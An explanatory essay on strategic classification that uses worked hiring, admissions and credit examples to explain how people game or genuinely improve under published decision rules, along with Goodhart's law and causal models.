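# Gaming or improvement: how people respond to the rules that judge them

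## What happens when people know the rule that judges them?

Banks, schools and employers often use statistical models to decide who gets a loan, a university place or an interview, and applicants who know something about the model have a reason to change whatever it measures. Strategic classification, a field of machine learning with older roots in economics, studies how people respond to such rules. In *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning*, a 2025 survey of the field, Podimata mentions people who open extra credit accounts before applying for a loan, and students who retake the GRE (an admissions test for graduate study) or switch schools to get a better class rank. Researchers call a change that raises only the score *gaming*, and a change that raises the quality the score is meant to measure *improvement*. Switching schools for the rank is gaming because it makes a student no more able,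 while studying more may well be improvement.

A hiring example from Miller, Milli and Hardt (2020), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, illustrates the remaining terms. A software company uses a statistical filter to sort job applications. It wants skilled engineers but can't observe skill, the *target* (written Y), when it has to decide. It can observe *features*, which are measured attributes such as employment history, coding-test scores and contributions to open-source projects (software whose code anyone may read and modify). The *decision rule*, or classifier, is the function that turns those features into a score or a yes-or-no answer. The company is the *designer* because it chooses the rule. Each applicant is an *agent*, someone who faces the rule and can respond to it. Some applicants will realise that the filter counts open-source work, and will polish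 their résumés or spend more evenings on open source. Any change an agent makes because of the rule is an *adaptation*.

If nobody adapted, the company would have an ordinary prediction problem. It would find the features that went with skill among past hires and use them to judge new applicants. That works as long as new applicants resemble past ones, but applicants who know the rule have a reason to change the features it uses. Keeping the rule secret only partly helps, because it can leak, outsiders can often work it out from its decisions, and regulation sometimes requires disclosure. So it makes sense to ask what the company should do if everyone knows the rule.

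### The game between designer and agent

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) gave the question its standard mathematical form. It opens with an example from school admissions. Researchers have found that a student's success at school correlates strongly with the number of books in the parents' household, so an admissions office might want to count books. But books are cheap, and parents who know about the count can fill an attic with books nobody reads.

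The game has two players, whom Hardt and colleagues call Jury and Contestant. Jury is the designer and moves first, by publishing a classifier *f* that assigns +1 (accept) or −1 (reject) to every possible set of features. Contestant is the agent. Contestant starts with features *x*, looks at *f*, and may move to some other features *y* at a price *c(x, y)*. The function *c* is the *cost function*, and both players know it. Contestant then picks the *best response*, the move with the largest benefit after costs:

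Δ(x) = the *y* that maximises f(y) − c(x, y).

Acceptance lifts the first term from −1 to +1, a gain of 2, so a rejected agent moves only if some accepted set of features lies within reach for less than 2. Jury's payoff is the probability that the verdict after the move is the right one for the person who made it:

Pr[ h(x) = f(Δ(x)) ],

where *h* gives the correct verdict. The *x* inside *h* is the original one. Whatever Contestant does afterwards, the correct verdict stays where it was, and this is how the assumption of a fixed target enters the mathematics. Game theorists call a contest in which one side commits itself first a Stackelberg game. Here it means that Jury looks for the rule that will be most accurate once everyone has responded, which need not be the rule that best fits the old data.

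A case with one feature shows what that involves. Suppose the software company condenses each applicant's open-source record into a score from 0 to 100, and suppose that, before anyone knew about the score, applicants at 70 or above had the skill the company needs and applicants below 70 did not. An interview is worth 1 to an applicant. Each extra point costs 0.1, spent on trivial edits to public projects that do nothing for anyone's skill. The company announces a pass mark of 70. An applicant who starts at 64 can reach it for 0.6 and comes out 0.4 ahead. An applicant at 55 would have to pay 1.5 for something worth 1, and stays put. The break-even point is 60, where cost and benefit are equal. If applicants who break even make the effort, everyone from 60 up reaches 70. (Hardt and colleagues assume that an indifferent agent does not move, which excludes the applicant at exactly 60 and changes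 nothing else.)

With 1,000 applicants spread evenly over the scale, 300 have the skill and 400 now pass. A quarter of the people the company interviews are unqualified. They all score exactly 70, so the company can't use the score to tell them apart from applicants who already had a 70.

The remedy is to raise the pass mark to 80. An applicant who starts at 70 is still just willing to reach it, because the 10 extra points cost 1, the same as the benefit of passing. For an applicant who starts at 69, the cost would be 1.1. The 300 who pass are therefore the ones the company would have picked if nobody had known the rule. In general, the designer raises the old cutoff by the most points an agent is willing to add, which is the benefit divided by the cost per point. Here that gives 70 + 1/0.1 = 80. Applicants who start between 70 and 80 must now fake a few points to get what they deserved anyway,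 but the selection is right.

The company can set the right pass mark only if it knows how much each point costs applicants. If a point costs 0.05, applicants can raise their scores by 20 points, and a pass mark of 80 again lets in everyone who started at 60 or above. If a point costs 0.2, nobody raises their score by more than 5 points, and the company turns away the 50 skilled applicants who started between 70 and 75.

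Hardt and colleagues proved that a version of this shift works with any number of features, provided the cost function is what they call separable. In the simplest separable case, every set of features has a value *g*, and moving from x to y costs max{0, g(y) − g(x)}. A family that goes from 50 books to 100, for example, pays for 50 books. Agents can move freely between sets of features with the same *g*, so the designer gains nothing by accepting one and rejecting another. The designer therefore needs to consider only rules that accept everyone whose *g* is at least some threshold *s*. To choose *s*, their algorithm takes a sample of people whose correct verdicts the designer knows. For each candidate *s*, it counts the mistakes that would result from accepting everyone who started above *s* − 2, because those people will find it worthwhile to reach *s*. It then picks the *s* with the fewest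 mistakes. The 2 corresponds to the 10 points in the hiring example.

When each feature takes a fixed amount of money or effort per unit to raise, the resulting rule weights features by how hard they are to fake. How well they predicted the target in the old data affects only where the cutoff falls. A count of books would get very little weight, however closely it tracked school success, because books are cheap.

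The proof depends on the form of the cost function. Hardt and colleagues showed that for arbitrary cost functions, even getting close to the best possible rule is NP-hard, so no efficient method works in all cases unless P = NP. They also tested their algorithm on 7,076 short reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, half of them spam. Their cost function reflected the fact that deleting a web link costs a spammer revenue, while adding words to a message takes little effort. They gave the algorithm a deliberately inaccurate cost function and had simulated spammers respond according to a different one. The algorithm still beat a support vector machine, a standard classifier that took no account of gaming, even when the spammers gamed only a little. This is decent evidence that the method tolerates errors in the cost function, but it doesn't show how real spammers behave, because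 the simulated ones were programmed to respond optimally and Hardt and colleagues themselves call the cost figures "rather arbitrary".

An *adaptation model* is a set of assumptions about which actions agents can take, how much effort or money each one takes, what agents know, and how they choose. The model in this game makes the strong assumption that agents know the rule exactly and calculate perfectly. Podimata reports that the vast majority of later work still assumes agents choose their best response, and that most of it also assumes they fully know the rule, although real applicants seldom do.

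### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

Economists and social scientists had noticed the problem decades earlier. In the early 1970s, central banks began using the money supply as a guide to control inflation, and each tended to pick the measure of money that had tracked national income most steadily. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, and the measures the banks had picked seemed to do worst. This account comes from *Goodhart's law* (2018), a blog's repost of an encyclopedia entry written in the first person as the British economist Charles Goodhart. Goodhart noted the pattern in a paper for a Sydney conference in July 1975. The Reserve Bank of Australia lists that paper as the first reference to what became Goodhart's law. Its original wording was that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes". The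 encyclopedia entry calls this a "humorous, throwaway line" based on limited observation.

The best-known version is later and shorter. It comes from *‘Improving ratings’* (Strathern, 1997), an anthropologist's commentary on the auditing of British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." (Her "target" is the number that people chase, called the score in strategic classification, rather than the quality Y.) The name is now used well beyond monetary policy. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) uses it for several distinct ways in which pushing a system harder on some metric stops helping or begins to do damage.

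The American psychologist Donald Campbell had reached a similar conclusion by looking at schools and police departments. He presented a version of *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976) in Hungary in May 1974, a year before the Sydney conference. In the reprinted text, Campbell (2011) states two "pessimistic laws" about any number that officials use to make social decisions. The more they use it, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures", and the more likely it is to distort the process it is meant to monitor.

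Campbell's cases show both effects. In Texarkana, private contractors taught children who had fallen behind at school. Their fees depended on each pupil's gain in test scores, and they taught the answers to items on the final test. Police departments under pressure over their "clearance rate", the share of crimes solved, could decline to record a complaint until they had solved it. Worse, a burglar caught in the act could get a lighter sentence by confessing to other unsolved burglaries, some of which he had probably not committed. Campbell admits that the evidence is "predominantly anecdotal". The closest the paper comes to a comparison is in Chicago, where people distrusted the voting figures, despite elaborate safeguards, but trusted the census, which had few. Votes had long decided who got jobs and money, but until recently nobody had used the local census figures for political decisions.

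These laws are good warnings, but they don't settle whether people have gamed a measure or improved. Strathern's own example is the upper second-class degree in British universities: the more everyone expects students to get one, the less it distinguishes one student from another. That would happen if examiners had become lenient, but also if students had worked harder and learned more, which would be a good outcome even though the grade had become a poorer measure. Campbell does claim that the underlying process suffers, but in his cases somebody found a shortcut, so they cannot show what happens when the easiest way to raise the number is to do the job better.

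A measure can also keep predicting well while the people it judges waste effort on gaming it, so its accuracy doesn't show whether their response was worthwhile. In *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning*, Hennessy and Goodhart (2023) study a statistician who fits a prediction formula to honest data and then publishes it. Future agents inflate their features to get a higher prediction. Suppose the formula adds 0.5 to the prediction for each unit of some feature, and inflating the feature by *a* units costs 0.05*a*². The best response is to inflate by 5 units, which raises the prediction by 2.5 and costs 1.25. The statistician can foresee this and subtract 2.5 from everyone's prediction, which makes the formula as accurate as it was on honest data. (If costs depend on the percentage by which an agent inflates a feature, the statistician has to lower the formula's slopes instead.) The agents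 then get the same predictions as if they had all been honest, but they still bear the cost of inflating, because any agent who stopped would save 1.25 and lose 2.5.

### What causes what

Judging the response itself requires knowing what an action changes, and researchers use a *causal model* to work that out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* explains that such a model predicts the effects of interventions and assigns truth or probability to claims about what would have happened otherwise. People usually draw it as a *causal graph*, with a dot for each quantity and an arrow from each quantity to any other it directly affects.

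The graph for the open-source example needs only two dots, skill and contributions. Past data show that applicants with more contributions tend to be more skilled. Miller and colleagues point out that two different graphs could produce this pattern. The arrow might run from skill to contributions, because good engineers are more inclined to take part in open-source projects, or from contributions to skill, because people learn by taking part. We can't tell from the pattern alone which graph is right.

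An *intervention* shows the difference. To intervene on a quantity is to set it directly, overriding whatever normally determines it. The change then affects whatever the arrows from that quantity lead to. An applicant who decides to make more contributions because of the filter is intervening on contributions. This raises the applicant's skill if the arrow runs from contributions to skill, but not if it runs the other way.

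A *counterfactual* is the same question about one particular person: given what we know about this applicant, how skilled would she have been with a different record? Say she has 5 contributions and a skill of 53. Suppose first that contributions build skill, according to the formula skill = 40 + 2 × contributions + everything else about her. "Everything else" must then equal 3. If we keep that 3 and change her contributions to 10, her skill becomes 63. Now suppose instead that skill leads to contributions, according to the formula contributions = skill/10 + everything else. Setting contributions to 10 replaces this formula but doesn't change anything that determines her skill, which stays at 53. The calculation holds the rest of the person constant, whereas the average applicant with 10 contributions may differ from her in many other ways.

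The game of Hardt and colleagues assumes that no chain of causal arrows leads from the features to the target, as *Discovering Optimal Scoring Mechanisms in Causal Strategic Prediction* (2023) points out. The features may be effects of the target, or may share a cause with it, as long as agents cannot alter the shared cause. The attic full of books fits this assumption well enough, because parents who care about reading may both own books and raise good students, and buying books in bulk does not make anyone care about reading.

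Miller and colleagues interpret the same mathematics in nearly the opposite way. Because *h* maps a person's features to their true quality, they treat it as the strongest possible causal model, one in which features fully determine the target. On that reading, an applicant who climbed from 64 to 70 would now deserve to pass. The notation for *h* alone permits either interpretation, but Jury's payoff checks the verdict against the agent's original features, which rules out credit for anything the agent does afterward.

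Many later researchers have dropped this restriction. *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* (2026), for instance, identifies the unchanging label as the classical assumption and relaxes it. The example of the 1,000 applicants shows how much depends on that assumption. Suppose the numbers stay the same, but the extra points now come from real programming work, and anyone who works up to 70 acquires the skill that used to go with that score. The best responses do not change, and everyone from 60 up still reaches the pass mark. But all 400 who pass are now qualified, and a pass mark of 80, which was the perfect correction for faking, would discourage 100 people who would otherwise have become good engineers. The scores pile up at 70 in both cases, so the company cannot tell from them alone whether its rule has produced 100 engineers or 100 padded records.

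## How is gaming told apart from improvement?

When applicants bunch up at the pass mark, the company still has to work out how they got there, which is sometimes easy. In *The Algorithm Game*, the legal scholars Bambauer and Zarsky (2018) imagine a program that estimates people's health from their food purchases and from a Fitbit, a wristband that counts steps. People can raise their estimate by exercising and eating well, which also makes them healthier. They can also raise it without changing their health, by buying carrots they don't eat and putting the Fitbit on a dog while they watch television. Bambauer and Zarsky count only the second approach as gaming.

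The example is easy because everyone knows roughly what makes people healthy. For harder cases, researchers have distinguished gaming from improvement in four ways, which can give different answers for the same action.

### The same people with and without the rule

Miller and colleagues turned the idea into a formula. Let Y be the quality a person would have if the rule *f* did not exist, and Y(f) the quality the same person has after responding to it. The improvement due to the rule is the average difference over the whole population:

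I(f) = E[ Y(f) − Y ],

where E means "the average of". If I(f) is above zero, Miller and colleagues say that the rule incentivises improvement. If it is zero or below, they say that it incentivises gaming.

Working out Y(f) requires an adaptation model to predict which features each person will change and a causal model to determine how those changes affect Y.

In the example of the 1,000 applicants, let Y be 1 for an applicant who has the skill and 0 for one who doesn't. Without the rule, the average of Y is 0.3. If the 100 applicants who raise their scores to the pass mark of 70 do it through real programming work, the average rises to 0.4 and I(f) = 0.1. If they make trivial edits, the average stays at 0.3 and I(f) = 0.

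There is also a version for people who start with particular features *x*:

I(f; x) = E[ Y(f) − Y | X = x ],

where the bar means "among people with". For applicants who start at 64, this is 1 if they do real work and 0 if they make trivial edits. For applicants who start at 55 it is 0 in both cases, because they stay put. Averaging over all the starting points gives I(f) again: in the real-work case, 100 applicants gain 1 each and 900 gain nothing.

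Miller and colleagues point out that I(f) is a treatment effect, like the effect of a drug, with exposure to the rule as the treatment. The baseline is therefore the same people without the rule, and last year's applicants may be a poor substitute for them. Suppose the share of skilled applicants rises from 30% to 45% in the year after the company publishes its filter, but better university courses would have raised it to 35% anyway. The rule caused a rise of 10 percentage points, but a before-and-after comparison would give 15. A drug trial would use a control group to estimate the 35%. If every applicant knows about the filter, the company has no control group and can estimate the effect only by making further assumptions about what causes what.

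People can accept this definition and still disagree about cases. Bambauer and Zarsky class home buyers who start using credit cards and paying them off as gamers, because they think this doesn't make anyone a more responsible borrower. *When Users Control the Algorithms* (Burrell, Kahn and colleagues, 2019) cites their definition but gives paying off debt to become more creditworthy as an example of what is not gaming. The two actions differ a little, but the main disagreement is about whether paying bills makes a person a better credit risk, which the definition leaves open.

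### Naming the right actions in advance

A designer can also start from the behaviour it wants. *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2019) describes a teacher who wants students to study but sees only their test and homework scores. Students can raise the test score by cheating, the homework score by looking up answers online, or both by studying. The designer names an *effort profile*, the amount of effort to put into each available activity, and a rule succeeds if people's best response is to follow that profile. Effort the designer wants counts as improvement, while other effort that only raises the measured features counts as gaming.

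This works well when people agree about the activities, but often they don't. Kleinberg and Raghavan quote the education researcher Daniel Koretz, who lists seven things teachers do to prepare a class for a test: working more effectively, teaching more, working harder, reallocation, alignment, coaching and cheating. Supporters of high-stakes testing want the first three, and presumably nobody wants cheating. Reallocation is harder to classify. If a teacher moves hours from history to mathematics because the test covers mathematics, pupils may well learn more mathematics and less history. Whether that is an improvement depends on what the school is for, so somebody has to decide that before the designer can put reallocation on either list.

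The designer also has to be right about what each activity does. Miller and colleagues note that knowing which kinds of effort lead to improvement is already causal knowledge. Their example is employers who reward punctuality because they believe it raises productivity. The belief is plausible, but the evidence the paper cites contradicts it. Workers who start arriving on time are doing what the employer asked, but if they get no more done, I(f) for productivity is still zero.

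Many mathematical models avoid the problem by building the answer into the actions. *Sequential Strategic Classification with Multi-Stage Selective Classifiers* (2026) separates improvement actions, which change both a person's true attribute and the observable feature, from gaming actions, which change only the feature. In symbols, with *a* and *b* as positive amounts:

improve: (x, y) → (x + a, y + b)

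game: (x, y) → (x + a, y)

This is Miller and colleagues' definition, but it assumes the answer to the causal question. That assumption is reasonable for studying other things, such as what happens over many rounds of decisions, because the researcher always knows who has improved. It is a problem when the labels are applied to real activities, since the same activity can affect people differently. Fifty practice problems may teach a beginner to program but teach an experienced engineer only the format of the test. *The Role of Causal Features in Strategic Classification for Robustness and Alignment* (2026) points out that whether a change is improvement or gaming depends on the underlying causal model, so a mistaken causal claim can lead to the wrong label.

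Other models sort people into gamers and improvers before the rule exists. In these models, a better rule can't turn a gamer into an improver, which is often what the designer wants.

### Reading improvement off old data

All of these approaches require somebody to know what the actions cause. Shrivastava and colleagues, in *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements*, replace that knowledge with an assumption about statistics the designer already has. Let

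η(x) = Pr[ Y = 1 | X = x ]

be the success rate among people who had features *x* before the rule existed. Shrivastava and colleagues assume that anyone who moves from *x* to new features *x′* acquires the success rate previously seen there, η(x′).

Suppose 30% of applicants with a thin open-source record could do the job, and 65% of applicants with a long one. An applicant who builds up a long record because of the filter now counts as having a 65% chance. The model gets there by leaving everyone who was already qualified alone and giving each unqualified person who moves a chance of

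(η(x′) − η(x)) / (1 − η(x)) = (0.65 − 0.30) / 0.70 = 0.5

of becoming qualified. Half of the 70% who could not do the job now can, and 30% + 35% = 65%.

The designer can estimate η from ordinary records, without first sorting features into those that affect the target and those that only predict it. Shrivastava and colleagues argue that this sorting takes knowledge of the field that designers often lack. Earlier work relied on similar assumptions, and Miller and colleagues point to one paper that explicitly assumes the success rate at given features stays the same when people change their features.

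The assumption holds if the old differences in success were due entirely to the features, and if deliberately changing a feature has the same effect as having had it all along. A lottery for places on a programming course would nearly meet these conditions, because winners would differ from losers only in having taken the course. If 65% of the winners and 30% of the losers could later do the job, an applicant who takes the course because of the filter could expect the same benefit, provided he works as hard as the winners did. Someone who only wants the certificate might learn less.

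The assumption fails in the example of the books in the attic. Suppose 80% of children from homes with 200 books do well at school, compared with 50% of children from homes with 50, and the whole gap is due to the parents' love of reading. To impress the admissions office, 1,000 families with 50 books each buy 150 more in bulk. Under the assumption, these children now have an 80% success rate, so 300 more of them will do well. In fact, the purchases help none of them, so I(f) is zero, and the model has counted gaming by all 1,000 families as a large improvement.

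Many cases probably fall between the lottery and the attic. For example, open-source work may teach people something, but those who did a lot of it in the past were also keener to begin with. Their success rates would then overstate the real gain from doing the work.

Shrivastava and colleagues also assume that η never falls when a feature rises, and agents in their model only ever raise features. No response to a rule can therefore lower anyone's chance of being qualified, and a response can be completely useless only where the old success rate was flat.

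Their experiments can't show whether the assumption is true. In one, based on American census data, 2,310 of the 2,640 people who changed their features in response to the classifier "improved". But the people were simulated, and a person counted as improved if a random draw from the assumed success rate turned a negative label into a positive one. Shrivastava and colleagues say that their model best suits features that are skills or substantial credentials "rather than mere signals", and they leave causal models that separate improvement from gaming to future work. As they suggest, the method seems useful where someone already has good reason to think that the features help cause the outcome being predicted.

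### What an average can hide

Of the four approaches, only the comparison with and without the rule directly measures what happened to the target. Its weaknesses come from reducing the result to one number and then classifying that number as either gaming or improvement.

The formal definition of gaming is wider than the informal one because it covers every rule for which I(f) is zero or negative. Suppose the company interviews everyone born on an even-numbered day. Applicants can't change their birthdays, so I(f) is zero, and this rule "incentivises gaming" under the formal definition even though no applicant has done anything.

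The definition also counts it as gaming when a rule does harm. Kleinberg and Raghavan cite an example from the writer Virginia Eubanks, in which software scores families for the risk of child neglect or abuse, partly on their past use of public services, including food stamps and public housing. Eubanks argues that this could lead families to avoid such help for fear of being labeled high-risk. If their children end up worse off, I(f) for child welfare is negative, so the response counts as gaming. Kleinberg and Raghavan say that such cases don't necessarily fit the intuitive notion of gaming. Their own approach can handle this one more naturally, because a designer can list avoiding food stamps as a behavior it doesn't want.

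A positive average can also conceal people who only game, or who get worse. Suppose 600 of the company's 1,000 applicants are students and 400 have full-time jobs. The students respond to the filter by building real projects, and their skill rises by 5 points. The workers have little free time, so they pad their records and learn nothing. Then

I(f) = 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 0 = 3,

and the rule counts as one that incentivises improvement, although four applicants in ten have only gamed it. Now suppose the workers find the time for padding by dropping an evening course, and lose 4 points of skill. I(f) is 0.6 × 5 − 0.4 × 4 = 1.4, which is still positive. The error can go the other way as well. If 900 people gain 1 point each and 100 people lose 10, the average is −0.1, and a rule that helped nine people in ten falls under gaming.

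The version for particular features, I(f; x), solves part of this. If employment status is one of the features, the students show up as +5 and the workers as −4. But I(f; x) is still an average over everyone with the same features. A beginner and an experienced engineer with a thin public record might both start at 64 and do the same practice problems. If the beginner gains 6 points of skill and the engineer gains none, I(f; 64) is 3 for a group split equally between such people, though neither gained 3. The rule's effect on one person is Y(f) − Y, and nobody can observe both terms, because each person either faced the rule or didn't.

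Finally, one person can game and improve at the same time. Suppose an applicant spends 10 hours learning a new programming language, which adds 5 points to her score and 2 to her skill, and 30 hours on padding, which adds 15 points to her score and nothing to her skill. She counts as having improved because her skill went up, though padding took three quarters of her time and produced three quarters of her extra points. Bambauer and Zarsky might well call this gaming. They say in a footnote that if the carrots and the dog did make someone slightly healthier, the gain would be trivial next to the gain in the estimate. They give no threshold for "trivial", and any threshold would be somewhat arbitrary. Giving both numbers, here 20 points of score and 2 points of skill, is more informative than choosing between "gaming" and "improvement".

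### Can gaming be justified?

Whether an adaptation raised the target is a causal question, separate from whether anyone did wrong. Miller and colleagues mainly take the decision maker's point of view, and acknowledge that "good" and "bad" in this context usually mean good or bad for whoever operates the system. Bambauer and Zarsky use "gaming" as a neutral term, much as game theorists use "game", and think gamers' motives range from parasitic to noble.

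The two questions most clearly have different answers when the rule was wrong about someone. Take an engineer who has spent years on private projects and has no public record. She uploads some old code, and her score on the filter goes from 40 to 75. Her skill hasn't changed, so by the definition of Miller and colleagues she has gamed the filter. But she has deceived nobody, and the filter now gives the right answer.

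Burrell and colleagues collected 8,875 tweets from late 2018 and early 2019 that mentioned the "Twitter algorithm". In a sample of 718, they judged that 17% involved attempts to control it. One user thought that the site was suspending accounts for using the word "kill", even in jokes, and sarcastically suggested writing "kale" instead. Others urged people to criticise politicians by posting screenshots of their tweets, because an ordinary retweet would count as engagement and spread the original further. Swapping "kale" for "kill" doesn't make a tweet any less threatening, so it is gaming in Bambauer and Zarsky's sense. But if the tweet was a joke, the swap also corrects a mistake. Burrell and colleagues conclude that many such attempts are well justified, though they recognise that people can use similar tricks to organise mob harassment. Because they only looked at tweets that mentioned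 the algorithm, their sample shows that such motives exist but provides little evidence of how common they are.

In practice, the operator of the system often decides what is legitimate. In 2011 *The New York Times* reported that the retailer JC Penney had risen in Google's search results because large numbers of irrelevant pages linked to its site. Google responded by sharply lowering its ranking. Malte Ziewitz used the case in a 2019 study of British consultants who help websites rank higher. *Rethinking Gaming* (Kozlowska, 2021) summarises the study. The links made JC Penney's pages no more relevant, so the causal question is easy to answer. But Google wrote the guidelines on acceptable optimisation, enforced them, and had its own profits to protect. Ziewitz found that the consultants constantly had to work out where acceptable practice ended, and he argues that talk of "gaming the system"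 obscures this by assuming that users are simply good or bad. Kozlowska asks, for example, whether websites may trade links but not pay for them, and whether a struggling small business deserves more leeway than a big retailer.

An accusation of gaming can also serve the interests of whoever makes it. Companies and governments often say that they must keep their decision rules secret because people would otherwise game them. *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy* (Cofone and Strandburg, 2019) disputes this, arguing that people can game such rules only in a narrow range of situations, even after substantial disclosure. Bambauer and Zarsky suggest that people are more likely to call gaming a rule cheating when someone of low status does it, and shrewd when someone of high status does. They present this as a fair assumption, and it is plausible, but they give no data for it.

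Gaming still often harms other people. American police have used signs such as a single key on the keychain, fast-food bags and an air freshener to pick out cars that might be carrying drugs. Bambauer and Zarsky argue that large drug rings have the strongest incentive and the most resources to learn these signs. Once the rings avoid the signs, the police search more innocent drivers and petty criminals, and catch fewer of the people they are looking for. Gaming usually takes information, time and money, so it tends to favour people who have them. Countermeasures can also be unfair, because a designer who switches to features that are hard to change, such as postcode or occupation, may shift the errors onto people in poor neighbourhoods or low-paid jobs.

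On the other side, Bambauer and Zarsky value the control that gaming gives people over how others judge them, and the chance to protest against a rule they reject. They do not rank these values against accuracy, fairness and efficiency, and say that which matter more depends on context. One of their examples does seem clear. If a state uses the criminal law to persecute a group, helping people escape detection benefits the public. The fault is in what the rule is meant to detect, so making it more accurate would do more harm.

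For ordinary rules with a reasonable target, whether gaming is wrong depends largely on whether the rule would have given the person the wrong result and whether anyone else loses out. It's hard to see what the skilled applicants did wrong when they had to fake a few points to reach the raised pass mark of 80. They took nobody's place, and the company had chosen that mark expecting them to fake the points. An applicant who fakes her way from 64 to 70 under the lower pass mark has a much weaker excuse. She lacks the skill, and if the company can hold only 300 interviews, she may take one from somebody who has it.

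## Can a rule that reads only non-causal features produce improvement?

A *causal feature* is one that alters the target when somebody deliberately changes it. A *non-causal feature* predicts the target, but changing it doesn't affect the target. For a university that wants able students, time spent studying is probably causal and the number of books in the parents' house is not. Miller and colleagues show that a "convenient heuristic" for judging decision rules can give the wrong answer. The heuristic is to expect people to improve if a rule uses causal features and to game it if it uses non-causal ones. It is convenient because a designer would only have to check which features the rule uses.

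The shortcut holds under some assumptions. *The Role of Causal Features in Strategic Classification for Robustness and Alignment* uses the example of a bank predicting who will repay a loan. Income affects repayment, while education may only predict it, because education and repayment both depend on the borrower's social and economic background. If the bank reads only education, applicants get more education, which by assumption doesn't affect repayment. If it reads only income, they raise their incomes and become better able to repay.

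The shortcut works because of two assumptions in this model. The first is that raising one's income doesn't raise one's education, so an applicant can't improve his education score by earning more. The second is that making one change never makes another easier, because the paper's main theorem treats the effort of changing several features as a kind of distance (an L*p* norm). An applicant who faces a rule that reads only education therefore has no reason to change his income. If either assumption is dropped, the shortcut can fail.

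### When two changes are cheaper together

Miller and colleagues' counterexample has three quantities in a chain, X → Y → Z. Y equals X plus random noise, and Z equals Y plus more noise. It fits the software company if X is the amount an applicant practises programming, Y is skill and Z is the public record of open-source work. Practice builds skill, and skilled people build up longer records. The company's rule reads only Z and uses it as the applicant's score. Z is a non-causal feature, because padding the record does not improve skill.

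The applicant can change practice by an amount a₁ and the record by an amount a₂. The cost is half of a′Ca, where *a* is the pair (a₁, a₂) and C is a table of four numbers. Written out, that is

cost = ½ (C₁₁a₁² + 2C₁₂a₁a₂ + C₂₂a₂²).

C₁₁ and C₂₂ determine how expensive each change is by itself. C₁₂ determines how each change affects the price of the other. The applicant gains a₂ in score and chooses both amounts to maximise a₂ minus the cost. At the best choice, a little more of either change must bring in exactly what it costs. Practice earns no points, so the cost of a little more practice must be 0. Each extra unit of record earns 1 point, so its cost must be 1:

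C₁₁a₁ + C₁₂a₂ = 0

C₁₂a₁ + C₂₂a₂ = 1.

Miller and colleagues scale the costs so that the determinant, C₁₁C₂₂ − C₁₂², equals 1. The solution is then

a₁ = −C₁₂ and a₂ = C₁₁.

Skill moves one for one with practice and ignores the record, so I(f), the average rise in the target due to the rule, is −C₁₂. Three sets of costs, each with determinant 1, give three different results:

| Rows of C | Change in practice (X) | Change in record (Z) | Change in skill (Y) |
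|---|---|---|---|
| (2, −1), (−1, 1) | +1 | +2 | +1 |
| (1, 0), (0, 1) | 0 | +1 | 0 |
| (2, 1), (1, 1) | −1 | +2 | −1 |

The company uses the same rule throughout, and the causal graph is the same too. Only the costs differ.

With the first set of costs, an extra unit of practice costs 1 on its own and two extra units of record cost 2 on their own, but doing both costs only 1 in total. Economists call such activities *complements*, meaning that doing more of one lowers the cost of the other. An applicant who only padded her record would do best to add 1 point at a cost of 0.5, for a net gain of 0.5. If she also practises, she gets 2 points at a cost of 1, for a net gain of 1. So she practises even though the company gives her no credit for it. This could easily happen if people practise by writing small programs, because they then have code to publish.

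With the third set, making the same two changes together costs 5, and the activities are *substitutes*. Perhaps practice and padding take up the same free evenings. Adding 2 points to the record costs the applicant 2 if she practises as before, but only 1 if she practises one unit less, so she saves money by cutting practice. Her score goes up by 2 and her skill goes down by 1. The company would get better engineers if it ignored the record.

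Only the middle row matches the shortcut's prediction of pure gaming. In that row C₁₂ is zero, so doing more of one activity makes the other neither easier nor harder.

Miller and colleagues take the idea of complementarity from economics, where it applies to incentives in general. An economics textbook from Saylor Academy describes the usual pattern, in which a stronger incentive for one activity tends to increase its complements and decrease its substitutes. The counterexample proves that a rule reading only a non-causal feature can produce improvement, but not that this is common. Its figures are hypothetical, and a designer who wanted to rely on complementarity would need evidence that practice makes a public record easier to build.

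### When real work raises the score by itself

In the middle row, the graph has an arrow from skill to the record, so an applicant who practises should end up with a better record even if she never pads it. Oddly, the applicant in Miller and colleagues' calculation assumes that her record changes only by what she adds to it directly. She therefore expects no points from practice, and practises only if it makes padding easier.

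*Discovering Optimal Scoring Mechanisms in Causal Strategic Prediction* drops this restriction. In its model, whatever a person adds to one quantity carries through to everything downstream, and people take this into account when they decide what to do. A simple version shows the effect. Suppose each unit of practice adds one unit of skill, and each unit of skill adds one unit to the record. Doing *r* units of practice costs ½pr², and adding *g* units of padding costs ½qg². The two costs are separate, so there is no complementarity. The record rises by r + g, and the applicant maximises

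r + g − ½pr² − ½qg².

An extra unit of practice takes effort worth pr points and earns 1 point, so she stops at r = 1/p, and her skill rises by 1/p. By the same reasoning, she stops padding at g = 1/q.

If p and q are both 1, she does one unit of each, and her skill rises by 1. The earlier calculation for the middle row of the table used the same costs, rule and graph but gave no improvement. The only difference is whether she expects better skill to show up in her record.

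If practice takes four times as much effort as padding (p = 4 and q = 1), she does a quarter of a unit of practice and one unit of padding. Her skill still rises a little, although four fifths of her extra points come from padding. She still does some practice because effort rises with the square of the amount, so the first bit of any activity takes almost none. If effort rose in proportion to the amount, she would do only the activity that took less effort per point.

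The strength of the link from skill to the record matters as well. *Discovering Optimal Scoring Mechanisms in Causal Strategic Prediction* lets each unit of skill add α units to the record, and gives people a fixed budget to divide between real work and faking, with equal quadratic costs. Their best response has α times as much real work as faking. If the most that anyone could improve within the budget is 1, a rule that reads only the record produces an improvement of

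α / √(1 + α²).

For α = 0.1 this is about 0.1, so the rule mostly produces gaming. For α = 1 it is 0.71. For α = 10 it is 0.995, which is nearly as good as rewarding practice directly.

The paper uses admission to PhD programmes as an example. Committees want research ability and rely heavily on recommendation letters, which are an effect of research ability, not a cause. Applicants can't easily change their letters directly, so for many the best way to get a stronger one may be to do better research, even though the shortcut predicts gaming. Books in the attic are also non-causal, and letters are better only to the extent that they are harder to fake. An applicant who can choose between a strict referee and a generous one has a fairly easy way to get a better letter without new research.

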